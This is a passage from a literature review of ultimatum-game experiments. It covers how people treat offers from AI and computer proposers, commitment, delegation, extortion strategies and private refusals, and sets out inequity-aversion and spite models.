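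This fits poorly with the same people's behaviour elsewhere. They trusted ChatGPT less than a person and cooperated with it less. They also reported caring less about equality when an AI made the decision (2.99 against 3.26 on a 0 to 4 scale), which should have led responders to lower their minimums, but did not. When participants could not tell whether ChatGPT or a person had decided, they behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected others to hand over decisions often.

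Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found a clearer difference in the same direction. People were more likely to refuse disadvantageous offers from an AI system than from a person, and reported more negative emotions after unfair AI offers. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, cite this result and suggest a reason. People sometimes use machines to escape blame for a selfish choice, so a responder may see a low offer from someone's program as an attempt to exploit her.

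Niszczota and Antoniou asked 2,658 people, in samples representative of the United Kingdom and the United States, to rate how socially appropriate an action was. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, which encouraged them to report what they thought others believed instead of their own opinions. They rated refusing an offer from a program acting for a person as more appropriate than refusing the same offer from the person directly. Nobody in this experiment gave up money by refusing, so it shows only that people expect others to approve of refusing a machine.

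Together, these studies undermine the idea that people are simply softer on machines. In the older experiments, people were lenient towards a computer that had nothing to gain, but this leniency disappears when somebody profits from the program's offer.

### Programs that learn from refusals

Refusing can bring a responder better offers later if the proposer is a program that learns from her answers. Treiman and colleagues tested whether people take advantage of this.

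In their first experiment, participants played 24 rounds as responders. The researchers told 110 of them that their answers would train an AI that they would meet in a follow-up session, and a webcam icon on the screen reminded them of this in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, and the researchers promised 15% for the follow-up session.

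This gave the training group a selfish reason to refuse. Refusing 2 dollars cost a participant 10 cents if that round counted. If the AI learned to offer 5 dollars instead, she would gain an extra 45 cents in a follow-up round that counted. The training group refused more offers of 1 to 3 dollars than the other group (p = 0.01), and the two groups treated offers of 4 to 6 dollars alike.

The second experiment removed, for some participants, the selfish reason to train the AI. One group expected to meet the AI they trained, another learned that only other people would meet it, and a third heard nothing about training. Both training groups refused more unfair offers than the third group, and the researchers found no difference between the two (p = 0.69). People therefore gave up money to train the AI even when they would never face it themselves. Both training groups also refused more offers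 of 4 dollars, which suggests that training led people to raise their standard of fairness as well as enforce it more strictly.

Doing so cost well under a cent on average, because refusing 3 dollars meant losing 15 cents and the round had only a one in 24 chance of counting. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people may stop training the AI when more money is at stake, as they stop refusing low offers at very high stakes. The researchers also did not tell participants how the AI would use their answers, so each participant had to guess whether it would learn to make offers that people accept, maximise its own earnings or imitate the participants. Finally, people who trained the AI for others may have hoped that others were doing the same for them. An experiment without any follow-up session could test this.

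Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, extended the work to five studies and again found that people changed their behaviour to teach the AI the routines they wanted. WashU Arts & Sciences, part of the university where all three work, reports that each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and that people went on insisting on a fair share after the researchers told them their answers no longer trained the AI. Someone who rejects offers only to get better ones later should stop at that point. These participants had apparently formed a habit or adopted a stricter standard, which would help explain why people refuse strangers in one-off games.

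Responders sometimes try to influence proposers in general even when no learning program is involved. Güth and Kocher report that a few responders refused even in a version of the Yes-No game, where they could not see the offer. They seem to have refused mainly out of solidarity with other responders, who would suffer if proposers met no resistance and became greedier.

### Outcome, intention or later offers

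Refusal depends on more than the outcome, since Falk and colleagues changed it by changing the option that the proposer passed up. It also depends on more than intention, since voters in Georgia accepted unequal splits less readily than equal ones although researchers had assigned both. Improving later offers is probably not the only motive either, because the groups in Treiman's experiments who heard nothing about training had much less reason to refuse for that purpose, yet still refused some offers.

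The evidence best fits the view that people have a standard for an acceptable share and apply it unless something excuses the offer. A random draw, a proposer with no better option, or a computer that keeps nothing can all be excuses. The excuse has to be noticeable, which would explain why a sentence over the telephone or a silhouette on a screen has so little effect. A program's offer is not excused when a person profits from it. People are stricter when they have a chance to teach the proposer, but they refuse low offers even without that chance.

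The least certain part is how much the proposer's intention affects refusals. The experiments that found the largest effects were mostly small, and the largest experiment found no clear effect on how responders treat unequal offers. None of these experiments varied who chose the split, who profits from it, and whether the proposer can learn, while holding everything else the same, so a drop in refusals when the offer comes from a computer still has more than one possible explanation.

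## Do people refuse demands from a proposer who is committed in advance?

A readiness to refuse low offers can win a responder better ones, but only while the proposer is still free to choose. Suppose that before they met, the proposer signed a contract he cannot break, under which he keeps 9 euros out of 10 or gets nothing. The responder still chooses between 1 euro and nothing, but her readiness to refuse no longer helps her, because he cannot raise the offer even if he knows she will reject it.

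Advance commitment is the hardest case for anyone who defends refusal as a policy, because refusing cannot improve the demand the responder faces. Refusing can only make commitment contracts unprofitable, and so discourage proposers who have not yet signed one. If she never meets those proposers, she gives up the money she was offered and only other responders benefit.

The outcome also depends on what the proposer knew when he signed. If he had known that she refuses anything under 4 euros, he would have signed a contract to keep 6, and she would have done as well as in the ordinary game. He gains an advantage over her only if he signs first and she then gives way. If she also holds firm, both get nothing. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) traces this concern to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that binding oneself can force an opponent to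 concede, but that two people who do so at once may lock themselves into incompatible demands.

### A responder who can bind herself first

Chlaß and Miettinen recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, to divide 12 euros in pairs, using whole euros. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing, so agreeing earned the pair 10 euros more. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds, met a new partner in every round, and learned afterwards what both had chosen.

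The experiment had three treatments. In the standard ultimatum game, the responder stated her minimum acceptable offer without the proposer seeing it. In the unilateral treatment, she committed to a binding minimum that the proposer saw before he made his offer. In the simultaneous treatment, both players committed at the same time and saw each other's commitments before the proposer made his offer.

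If players want only money, the unilateral treatment reverses the roles in the ultimatum game. Suppose the responder commits to accept no less than c euros. The proposer can offer c and keep 12 − c, or offer less and get 2. Offering c earns him more if c is below 10 and the same if c is 10. If he offers c when it makes no difference to him, the responder should commit to 10 and leave him 2. Her commitment is then a take-it-or-leave-it demand that he can refuse, so the experiment bears on committed proposers even though the player who commits is called the responder.

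In the simultaneous treatment, the proposer gains nothing by committing. If he waits, he can see her commitment and make an offer that meets it. If he commits to keeping 6 and she commits to getting 7, the deal fails. In theory, he therefore makes no commitment and she again demands 10.

| Treatment | Who can commit | Predicted payoffs (proposer, responder) | Estimated payoffs after 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
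| Ultimatum | nobody | 12, 0 | 5.9, 3.6 |
| Unilateral | responder | 2, 10 | 5.7, 5.9 |
| Simultaneous | both | 2, 10 | 6.1, 6.0 |

Chlaß and Miettinen estimated the two players' payoffs separately, which is why the last pair adds up to slightly more than 12.

No responder committed to 10. Their commitments averaged an estimated 6.4 and clustered on 6, half of the money. The average is slightly high because the statistical model treats a commitment to 6 as a value between 6 and 7. In the ultimatum treatment, seven proposers tried to keep 10 euros or more, a total of 39 times. Proposers in the simultaneous treatment also committed to half, although they had no reason to commit at all, and by the end nearly everyone in both roles was asking for 5 or 6.

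Commitment also prevented most of the losses from failed agreements. Judging by the payoffs, about a quarter of the pairs in the ultimatum treatment still failed to agree at the end, while agreement in both commitment treatments was close to 100% in the late rounds. Responders gained more than 2 euros a round, and proposers earned about the same in all three treatments. *Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, reports the same main results.

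### How proposers reacted to demands above half

In the unilateral treatment, about a fifth of the responders' commitments stayed above half of the money throughout. A proposer who faced a demand for 7 euros could concede and keep 5, or refuse and get 2. Refusing cost him 3 euros and the responder 7.

Chlaß and Miettinen report the proposers' reactions mostly through payoffs and agreement rates. By the end, only about 3 pairs in 100 failed to agree, while about 20 in 100 involved a demand above half. Even if every failure came from such a demand, proposers must have conceded to most of them. They had been less willing to concede earlier, since agreement rose by more than one percentage point per round. Chlaß and Miettinen also conclude that proposers partly learned to concede.

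The proposers faced the problem described at the start of this section. Each session had 16 proposers and 16 responders, and every proposer met every responder once. A proposer who refused a demand for 7 might teach that responder to ask for less, but only the proposers who met the responder later would benefit. Refusals became less common, and demands remained high.

High demands became rarer over the rounds in the simultaneous treatment, but they persisted where proposers could choose each time whether to refuse. Most proposers in the simultaneous treatment had already committed to keep about half, so a responder who asked for 7 usually got nothing, whatever the proposer would have preferred once he saw her demand. This difference is what one would expect if a firm policy of refusal discourages commitments and case-by-case refusal does not. Other differences between the treatments may have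 contributed, such as how natural it seems to ask for half when both sides state a demand at once.

All of these demands were moderate. Nobody committed to demanding 10 of the 12 euros, so the experiment does not show whether proposers would also have learned to accept 2.

### Why did responders ask for so little?

Chlaß and Miettinen consider four explanations for the responders' restraint.

They reject inequity aversion as a full explanation. They argue that the unilateral treatment has almost exactly the same incentives as the ultimatum game with the roles reversed, so a dislike of inequality should have produced similar demands in both. But the roles aren't symmetric, because the proposer gets 2 euros from a breakdown and the responder gets nothing. If a split gives 8 euros to the player making the demand and 4 to the other, a responder who refuses it in the ultimatum game gives up 4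 euros and is still 2 behind. A proposer who refuses it from a committed responder gives up only 2 euros and goes from 4 behind to 2 ahead. Someone who hates being behind has much more reason to refuse as the proposer, and a responder who foresees this should ask for less. Inequity aversion is therefore a better explanation than they allow.

Responders' commitments were less aggressive than proposers' demands in total euros, but not as a share of what an agreement adds. Proposers in the ultimatum treatment kept about 7.2 euros on average, while responders mostly asked for 6. But the proposer would get 2 euros even without an agreement, so he was claiming 5.2 of the 10 euros that an agreement adds, while the responder was claiming 6.

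Another possible explanation is quantal-response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. It can explain why responders did not commit to 10. As a responder's demand approaches 10, the proposer loses less by refusing it, and so refuses more often. But the model also predicts that proposers in the simultaneous treatment would commit to less than responders, because proposers earn more by waiting, and this did not happen.

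Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity fits better. In their model, a player adds a fraction θ of the other player's money to his own, or subtracts it if the other player's earlier choice has put an equal split out of his reach. A proposer facing a responder committed to a demand c above 6 euros compares 12 − c − θc from conceding with 2 from refusing, so he refuses if c is greater than 10/(1 + θ). With θ = 1/4 he accepts demands of up to 8 euros. With θ = 2/3 he refuses anything over 6, which makes 6 the best commitment for the responder.

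They find that a single value of θ = 2/3 captures the data quite well. It fits the clustering at half but fits the late rounds of the unilateral treatment badly. A proposer with that θ would refuse every demand above half, yet most of those demands succeeded in the late rounds. Perhaps proposers differed in θ, or grew less spiteful with practice.

Their fourth explanation is that people care how much choice each player has. In the ultimatum game, the proposer chooses among a dozen meaningfully different offers, while the responder can only accept or refuse the one he makes. People may expect compensation for having so little say. A responder who can commit takes options away from the proposer, so she has less to complain about and he has less reason to compensate her.

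To test this, the researchers gave participants a questionnaire on moral reasoning. Responders who tended to argue from equal rights set higher minimums in the ultimatum treatment, but this link disappeared when responders could commit. In the unilateral treatment, proposers who argued this way kept less for themselves overall, though they were less generous when the responder's commitment was higher. These results support the idea but don't prove it, because they are correlations across several types of moral reasoning, some of which the researchers had not singled out beforehand.

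### Commitments with a way out

Few commitments outside a laboratory are unbreakable. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), responders chose how binding their commitments were. Before the proposer made an offer, the responder announced a minimum and chose the penalty she would pay for accepting less.

Suppose a responder announces a minimum of 6 euros, with a penalty of 2 for accepting less. If the proposer offers 3, she can accept, pay the penalty and keep 1 euro, which is better than nothing. The proposer can work this out, so the announcement protects her only against offers of 2 or less. With a penalty of 6, accepting any offer below 6 would leave her worse off than refusing, so the proposer has to take the announcement seriously.

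Fewer than 40% of the responders chose a penalty high enough to make their commitment fully credible, although proposers were more likely to give in to those who did. Women and responders who disliked inequality more often left themselves a way out. A responder who binds herself tightly risks a breakdown if the proposer is also set on a large share, but fear of this is unlikely to explain the weak commitments. In a further treatment, Chen and colleagues told responders the smallest share that their proposer would accept, and Chlaß and Miettinen, summarising the study, report that this information did not change how responders committed.

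This treatment comes close to having responders face a committed proposer. Knowing the proposer's position made responders neither more nor less demanding. But this result concerns the commitments responders chose, not whether they later accepted the proposer's offers.

People may also need practice before they see what commitment can do for them. In Poulsen's *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (2007), 254 participants in Copenhagen played a game in which one player demands a share of 100 points and then the other does. If the demands add up to more than 100, neither gets anything. A second player who sees a demand for 90 does best by asking for 10. But if she commits in advance not to look, and the first player knows it, he can no longer count on her to settle for what he leaves. They are then in effect choosing at the same time, and an even split is the obvious outcome.

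Second players learned not to look, but only after many of the 15 rounds. When first players could not find out whether second players had committed, refusing to look was useless, and second players learned to look much sooner. Poulsen thinks people come to the laboratory believing that information is always good. If commitment seems this strange at first, a one-round experiment will understate how many people would use it with experience. Refusing to look could also bring a player equality but hardly an advantage, so the game tells us little about how people treat someone who commits in order to exploit them.

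### Sending someone else to make the demand

A proposer can hire an agent and pay him more the less he gives the responder. If the responder knows the contract, she knows the agent has good reason not to be generous.

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested this in the ultimatum game. Proposers who used a delegate ended up with a larger share, whether the rules required a delegate or the proposer chose to use one. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, responders also benefited from using a delegate when the proposer could see how the delegate was paid. When the proposer could not see this, using a delegate reduced the responder's share, because proposers expected the delegate to accept worse offers than the responder would.

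Fershtman and Gneezy conclude that proposers gain from using a delegate for some reason other than commitment, because the rules of the ultimatum game already prevent a proposer from improving his offer, and a delegate does not make it any more final. One likely reason is that refusing would also hurt the delegate, who would lose his pay. Another is that the delegate draws some of the blame.

*Lying about Delegation* offers some support for the role of blame. In its experiment, a proposer could delegate the decision to a third player, or make it himself and claim he had delegated it. Responders accepted poor offers more readily when such lies were possible, and most readily when the third player could refuse to be the scapegoat, which 20% did. Responders may have found the claim more convincing when the third player was free to object. A proposer could benefit from seeming not to be responsible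 without actually being bound.

The evidence on delegation therefore shows that responders give way, but not necessarily because the proposer is committed. It also gives a reason to doubt that they would be as lenient towards a proposer who binds himself, because nobody shares the blame with him and refusing his offer hurts no third party.

### First movers in a market

In a Cournot market, two firms decide at the same time how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In a Stackelberg market, one firm commits to an output first, and the other has to take it as given when choosing its own.

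Suppose two firms produce the same good, and each unit earns 24 minus the total number of units produced. If the firms choose together, each produces 8 units and earns 64. If one moves first, it can produce 12. The other then does best by producing 6, which earns the leader 72 and the follower 36. The follower can punish the leader by producing more than 6, which drives the price down. Producing 8 lowers the follower's earnings by 4, to 32, and the leader's by 24, to 48. More generally, producing k units above its best reply costs the follower k² and the leader 12k. A small punishment therefore costs the follower very little, whereas an ultimatum responder has to give up her whole share to punish the proposer.

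In *Stackelberg Beats Cournot* (2001), Huck, Müller and Normann ran Stackelberg and Cournot markets, with some pairs staying together and others changing partners. Play in the Stackelberg markets deviated considerably from the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which they attributed to an aversion to being worse off than the leader. In the working-paper version, they report that when partners changed, total output was above the prediction in the Stackelberg markets and in line with it in the Cournot markets.

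Followers often punished leaders who tried to exploit their position. Given how followers responded, leaders would have earned much more by producing less than the theoretical optimum.

The same three economists' work on delegation shows what happens when players can anticipate this. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), firm owners could pay their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. The bonus encourages a manager to sell more, which in theory should lead the other firm's manager to cut back, so owners should choose it. They rarely did. This was reasonable because managers with different contracts did not respond to each other as theory predicts, so the bonus would not have been profitable. Commitments were rare because owners could not rely on the other side to back down, and refusal is supposed to deter commitment in the same way.

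However, a follower in a market can choose how severely to punish, while a responder facing a demand for 9 euros out of 10 can only accept or refuse. People would therefore probably refuse less often in an ultimatum game than market results suggest.

### Programs that extort

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can exploit the other without announcing a demand. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can choose his probabilities of cooperating so that, in the long run, he gains a fixed multiple of what the other player gains, with both gains measured relative to mutual betrayal. Theorists call this an extortion strategy.

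In one of Press and Dyson's examples, each player earns 3 points per round when both cooperate and 1 when both betray, while a lone betrayer earns 5 and his victim 0. The extortioner's strategy ensures that his average gain above the 1 point from mutual betrayal is always three times the other player's. If the other player always cooperates, she averages 1.91 points and the extortioner 3.73. If she always betrays, both end up with 1. Against this fixed strategy, she earns the most by always cooperating, just as an ultimatum responder earns the most by accepting, and for every point she gives up, the extortioner loses three.

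Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had people play against extortionate or generous computer programs. The extortionate programs earned more than every person they played against, but less than the generous programs, because people held back some of their cooperation. This lowered people's own earnings, but lowered the program's more.

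Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) obtained a different result in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. When the game was long enough and people knew that they were playing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and after some learning people cooperated about equally with both kinds of program. People have less reason to hold out against an opponent they know is a program and have watched for hundreds of rounds, because they are less likely to think it might change. The result depended on both the longer game and the knowledge that the opponent was a computer, so we cannot say how much each contributed. People may also mind losing to a machine less.

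### How a committed proposer would fare

People punish a committed opponent most clearly when punishment costs little and can be applied by degrees, as in the Stackelberg markets, or when they still hope to change his behaviour, as in the shorter extortion games. They concede more as they gain experience, when the demand is only a little above half, and when an intermediary stands between them and the person who profits. In the Jena experiment, most of the restraint came from the responders, who were the side that could commit. If they asked for only half because they expected proposers to refuse more, then the expectation of refusal was enough to limit their demands.

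It is less clear whether commitment makes disagreement more likely. Konrad and Thum argued that it does when people negotiate over who pays for a public good and each knows only their own costs. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014) tested this in the laboratory in *To Commit or not to Commit* and found that the effect was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for motives other than money.

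No experiment described here tests this section's opening case, in which a proposer chooses to bind himself irrevocably to an unfair split, the responder learns of it, and they play only once. In the Jena experiment, the player who could commit alone was the responder, and people conceded most after a dozen or more rounds. Only the first round was one-shot, with 48 pairs in each treatment. Fershtman and Gneezy's delegates added no commitment, the experimenter assigned market leaders to move first, and the extortioners were programs in a long game. *Competing for market shares* (Hörtnagl et al., 2019) describes experimental work on commitment in markets as still scarce, and work on commitment in ultimatum offers is at least as scarce.

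A direct test would let the proposer either stay free to choose or bind himself to a 9-to-1 split, and would compare how often responders refuse 1 euro in each case. Responders refuse low offers less often when the experimenter has left the proposer no fairer option. A proposer who binds himself also has no fairer option left, but he is responsible for that. If responders judge him by his decision to bind himself, they should refuse his offer at least as often as the same offer from a proposer who was free to offer more.

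## Do people refuse in private, and is the motive fairness, anger or spite?

A responder who refuses a demand that the proposer has committed to must want something other than a better offer. She may want others to see that she does not put up with bad treatment. In an ordinary laboratory game, the proposer and the experimenter who pays her can both form that impression. If that is her only reason for refusing, she should stop refusing once neither of them can find out what she chose.

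### Hiding the answer from the experimenter

Economists first worried about the experimenter's influence in dictator games, where many people give money away. Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith, in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity*, ran dictator games in which only the dictator could know how much he gave. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) describes the procedure. Twelve dictators each got an envelope with ten one-dollar bills and ten slips of paper, and two others each got an envelope with twenty slips and no money. Each dictator, alone, took out ten items and dropped the envelope, with the other ten still inside, into a shared box. An envelope full of paper could have come from a dictator who kept all the money or from one who never had any.

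Two thirds of these dictators left nothing, and fewer than 6% left half. In an ordinary 10-dollar dictator game run by Forsythe and colleagues, 79% left something and 20% left half. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people give mostly because of what others will think or do, and only a little because they privately care about equality.

Refusals might be a performance of the same kind. *Anonymity versus punishment in ultimatum bargaining* (Bolton and Zwick, 1995) tested this with three versions of a game for 4 dollars. The proposer chose between an equal split and an uneven one, which ranged from 2.20 and 1.80 to 3.80 and 0.20. The experimenter could see everyone's choices in the first version but not in the second. The third was an impunity game, where a responder who refused an uneven split lost their own share but the proposer kept theirs. The experimenter could see the choices in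 this version too. Each version had ten proposers and ten responders, who played ten games with a new partner each time.

Bolton and Zwick counted how often the proposer chose the uneven split and the responder accepted it, as players who want only money would. Over the last five rounds, this happened in 30% of the games the experimenter could observe, 46% of the games hidden from him and 100% of the impunity games. They concluded that the responder's power to punish explains behaviour in the ultimatum game much better than the experimenter's presence does.

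The rise from 30% to 46% does not by itself show that refusals fell, because the percentage is also lower when proposers are generous. The difference is eight games out of 50, played by the same 20 people, which is too few to rule out a modest effect of being watched. The 100% is more informative because it means that no responder refused an uneven offer in the last five impunity rounds. But every proposer was choosing the uneven split by then, so responders had also learned to expect nothing better.

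Bolton and colleagues later tested the effect of observation directly in dictator games and found none. They attributed the differences between earlier studies to the wording of the instructions. The question still matters for refusals. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2012) point out in *Big experimenter is watching you! Anonymity and prosocial behavior in the laboratory* that much of the evidence that people care about others' payoffs comes from experiments in which participants were not anonymous to the experimenter.

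### Hiding the answer from the proposer

*The Covered Response Ultimatum Game* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 1999) instead hid the responder's decision from the proposer. In Bonn and Jerusalem, 192 people played eight rounds, each with a new partner. The proposer could split 10 points evenly or keep 8 and offer 2, and the responder could refuse only the uneven offer. In the open version, the proposer saw the responder's decision at once. In the covered version, he learned only his total earnings at the end, from which he could work out how often responders had refused, but not which ones or in which rounds.

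On average over the six sessions of each version, responders refused 40.6% of uneven offers in the open version and 22.5% in the covered one. Abbink and colleagues think the difference comes from responders trying to build a reputation as a group. Nobody meets the same proposer twice, but a proposer who has just lost 8 points may make the next responder a better offer. If so, open refusals should become rarer towards the end, when fewer responders are left to benefit. They fell from 39.8% of uneven offers in the first four rounds to 29.1% in the last four. Covered refusals barely changed, from 24.2% to 21.4%, and in the last two rounds the versions hardly differed.

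The overall difference is uncertain. Refusal rates in the open sessions ranged from 10% to 80%, and with six sessions of each kind, the difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The decline over time is better supported (p = 0.015), and *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior* (2004), the published version of the work, also reports that open refusals fell to the level in the covered sessions.

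Responders refused more than a fifth of uneven offers even though refusing gave the proposer no information he could use. They were still punishing him, since each refusal took 8 points from him whether or not he knew who had refused.

### Refusals that hurt only the refuser

Refusing an offer in an impunity game does not punish the proposer. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues, compared the ultimatum game, the impunity game and a private impunity game, in which the proposer never learns of the refusal. Between 60% and 70% of responders refused unfair offers in the ultimatum game, compared with 30% to 40% in the impunity game and a similar share in the private version.

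Neither inequity aversion nor negative reciprocity can explain such refusals, so Yamagishi and colleagues attributed them to anger or moral disgust. They argued that these emotions make people ignore the immediate consequences, and so commit them to behaving consistently.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, pointed out that responders in the 2009 experiments could easily suspect that the experimenter would learn their decisions, even though the proposer never would. In two of the experiments, the same experimenter collected each responder's sealed envelope and later handed it back, perhaps with money in it. In the third, a computer recorded each answer.

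Ma and colleagues tested whether people refuse in private with 427 students in Hefei, China. Each student drew an envelope containing the rules, an offer and the money itself, and took it into a cubicle. Students took the money out to accept or left it in to refuse, then sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. An experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched some of the students, while the others were alone. Most envelopes (355) held 2 yuan out of 10.

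With an experimenter watching, 59.2% refused the 2 yuan when the proposer would hear of it and 58.3% when he would not. In the empty cubicle, 52.6% refused when the proposer would hear of it and 31.3% when nobody would know. Apparently one witness, whether the experimenter or the proposer, was enough to keep refusals above half. This would also explain why Yamagishi and colleagues saw no difference between their two impunity games, if their responders assumed that the experimenter knew.

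About half of the refusals therefore seem to depend on having an audience. Ma and colleagues conclude that negative emotions drive the other half, but their data don't establish this. To protect anonymity, they didn't ask responders how they felt, and a responder alone in a cubicle could also leave the money because she has a rule against accepting such offers or would think less of herself for taking it.

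Buskens and colleagues got a very different result in Utrecht. Their 156 students played 48 games with changing partners, alternating between blocks of 12 ultimatum games and blocks of 12 impunity games. The proposer could offer half or 20%. Only responders knew which game they were in, so proposers made uneven offers equally often in both, a little over 40% of the time. Proposers learned only their total at the end, so the impunity games count as private in the terms used here.

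Responders refused 33.3% of uneven offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game. Yet they said afterwards that uneven offers made them angrier in the impunity game. Their anger there averaged 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, between "a little" and "moderately". Buskens and colleagues suggest that they were frustrated at being unable to punish. If anger overrode calculation, responders should have refused more often in the impunity game, but they refused less often.

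| Experiment | Refusing hurts the proposer | Refusing is harmless, proposer is told | Refusing is harmless, proposer is not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamagishi and colleagues, 2009 | 60–70% | 30–40% | similar |
| Ma and colleagues, experimenter watching | not tested | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Ma and colleagues, nobody watching | not tested | 52.6% | 31.3% |
| Buskens and colleagues | 33.3% | not tested | 6.5% |

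### Why the rates differ so much

In the two experiments that ran both the ultimatum game and the impunity game, people refused much less when refusing did nothing to the proposer. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* reports the same pattern for offers of 10%, 20% and 30% of 50 yuan, and its participants also rated offers as less fair in the impunity game. About half of those who refuse in the ultimatum game still refused in the impunity game in Yamagishi's experiments, compared with a fifth in Utrecht.

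Secrecy cannot explain the gap. The Utrecht computers recorded every answer, and some responders wore scalp electrodes. Going by the Hefei results, they should have refused more often than people alone in a cubicle, but they refused far less often. The wording of the choice doesn't explain the gap either. Yamagishi's team had argued that Bolton and Zwick saw so few refusals because their participants chose among boxes of payments and never had to "accept" or "reject" an offer. Buskens and colleagues used those words and still found that only 6.5% refused.

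Buskens and colleagues attribute the gap to how earlier experiments produced their offers. When proposers know that a refusal can't reduce their payoff, they make more low offers, and responders get used to them. Researchers can prevent this by supplying the offers themselves, but responders may then doubt that a proposer exists or that the payoffs are as described. In Hefei there was no proposer. Responders who doubt the rules have less reason to treat the two games differently, so doubt could have raised refusals in the impunity game. It could equally have led people to treat the offer like one from a computer and accept it.

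Two other features of the Utrecht design probably matter more. Its responders had just played a dozen rounds in which refusing took 80% of the money from the proposer, so they almost certainly noticed that it now took nothing. Students in Hefei played once, with no other game for comparison. The Utrecht proposers also believed there was an even chance that they would lose money if the responder refused. In the usual impunity game the proposer knows that a refusal will have no effect on him, which gives the responder another reason to be offended by a low offer.

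Refusing repeatedly also costs more than refusing once, but Yamagishi and colleagues found about the same rate in a repeated version, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference in refusal rates. The high rates also come from Japan and China, and the low one from the Netherlands. Nobody has changed these features one at a time. The safest reading is that some people refuse in the private impunity game, and that their number depends heavily on how clearly they see that refusing is pointless. Among the 40 or so Utrecht responders who wore electrodes, eight people made all 24 refusals in the impunity game.

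### How much must a responder dislike being behind?

Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 theory expresses inequity aversion as a formula. A player's utility is her own money, minus *a* for every unit the other player is ahead of her, minus *b* for every unit she is ahead of him (Rotemberg, 2006, *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*).

Let the sum be 1 and the responder's share *s*, less than half. If she accepts, she has *s* and the proposer has 1 − *s*, so she is behind by 1 − 2*s* and her utility is *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*). If she refuses, both have nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore accepts if

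*s* ≥ *a*(1 − 2*s*), which rearranges to *s* ≥ *a* / (1 + 2*a*).

With *a* = 0 she accepts any offer. Her minimum acceptable offer is a quarter of the sum with *a* = 0.5, a third with *a* = 1, and 40% with *a* = 2. It stays below half however large *a* becomes. We can also calculate *a* from the smallest share *s* that someone accepts, since *a* = *s* / (1 − 2*s*). A person who holds out for 45% has an *a* of 4.5, nine times that of a person who holds out for 25%.

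A responder with *a* = 1 who accepts 2 euros out of 10 ends up 6 euros behind, for a utility of 2 − 6 = −4, so in the ultimatum game she prefers to refuse and get 0. In the impunity game, refusing leaves her with nothing and the proposer with 8, for a utility of −8, so she accepts. In general, accepting in the impunity game gives *s*(1 + *a*) more utility than refusing, a difference that is positive for every positive offer. The theory predicts the fall in refusals that Buskens and colleagues found, along with the resentment that goes with accepting. It predicts no refusals in the private impunity game.

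The theory does worse when only the proposer's alternatives change, as in the experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher. Rotemberg also cites an experiment by Kagel and Wolfe (2001), in which a refusal triggered a payment to a third person. A responder who dislikes having less than others should refuse less often as this payment grows, because refusing leaves her with less than the third person. The refusal rate did not depend significantly on the payment.

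Some people also refuse offers that give them more than the proposer. In a questionnaire, 26.1% of the Hefei students said they would turn down 9 yuan out of 10 in private. No money was at stake, but the questionnaire's refusal rate for an offer of 2 yuan was close to the rate with real envelopes (35.9% against 31.3%).

Rotemberg mainly objects to Fehr and Schmidt's account of proposers. In their model, a selfish proposer who knows the responder's *a* should offer exactly *a* / (1 + 2*a*), which is always less than half. To explain equal splits, Fehr and Schmidt assume that some people have a *b* above one half, so that they would rather give a euro to someone poorer than keep it. Such people would also split equally in a dictator game. But about half of Forsythe's proposers split equally in the ultimatum game, compared with about 20% in the dictator game. This objection doesn't affect the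 responder's threshold, which doesn't depend on *b*.

### Punishing greed, or harming anyone

Spite is giving something up to make someone else worse off. Every refusal in an ultimatum game fits that description, whatever the motive. Some economists also propose a spiteful taste, meaning that a person values other people's losses whether or not they have done anything to her.

Suppose a responder will pay up to *c* euros to take one euro from someone else. Refusing a share *s* of the pot costs her *s* and the proposer 1 − *s*, so she refuses if *s* < *c*(1 − *s*), which means any share below *c* / (1 + *c*). Rotemberg reports that Costa-Gomes and Zauner (2001) estimated from American ultimatum experiments that people would pay 54 cents to destroy a dollar of someone else's money, which implies that they would refuse shares below 35%.

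Someone who dislikes being behind will pay up to *a* / (1 + *a*) euros to take a euro from a person ahead of her. Substituting this amount for *c* gives a spite threshold of *a* / (1 + 2*a*), the same prediction as before. So we cannot tell from responses to low offers in an ordinary ultimatum game whether a responder is envious or spiteful. The two motives predict different behavior only when she is ahead, where a spiteful person would still pay to hurt the other player.

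The parameters in Levine's model (1998) imply that 72% of people would give up more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and that 20% would give up more than 95 cents. Rotemberg thinks this much spite is absurd, because with policing as it is, we should then see vandalism everywhere. In a laboratory study by Charness and Rabin (2002), by contrast, 73% of participants gave up 100 units so that someone else could gain 400.

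They also had people choose between taking 20 while another player got 80, and both getting nothing. Almost everybody took the 20. Responders who are offered 20% face the same payoffs but often refuse. The difference in behavior has to come from how they came to face the choice, which is hard to reconcile with either envy or a taste for spite.

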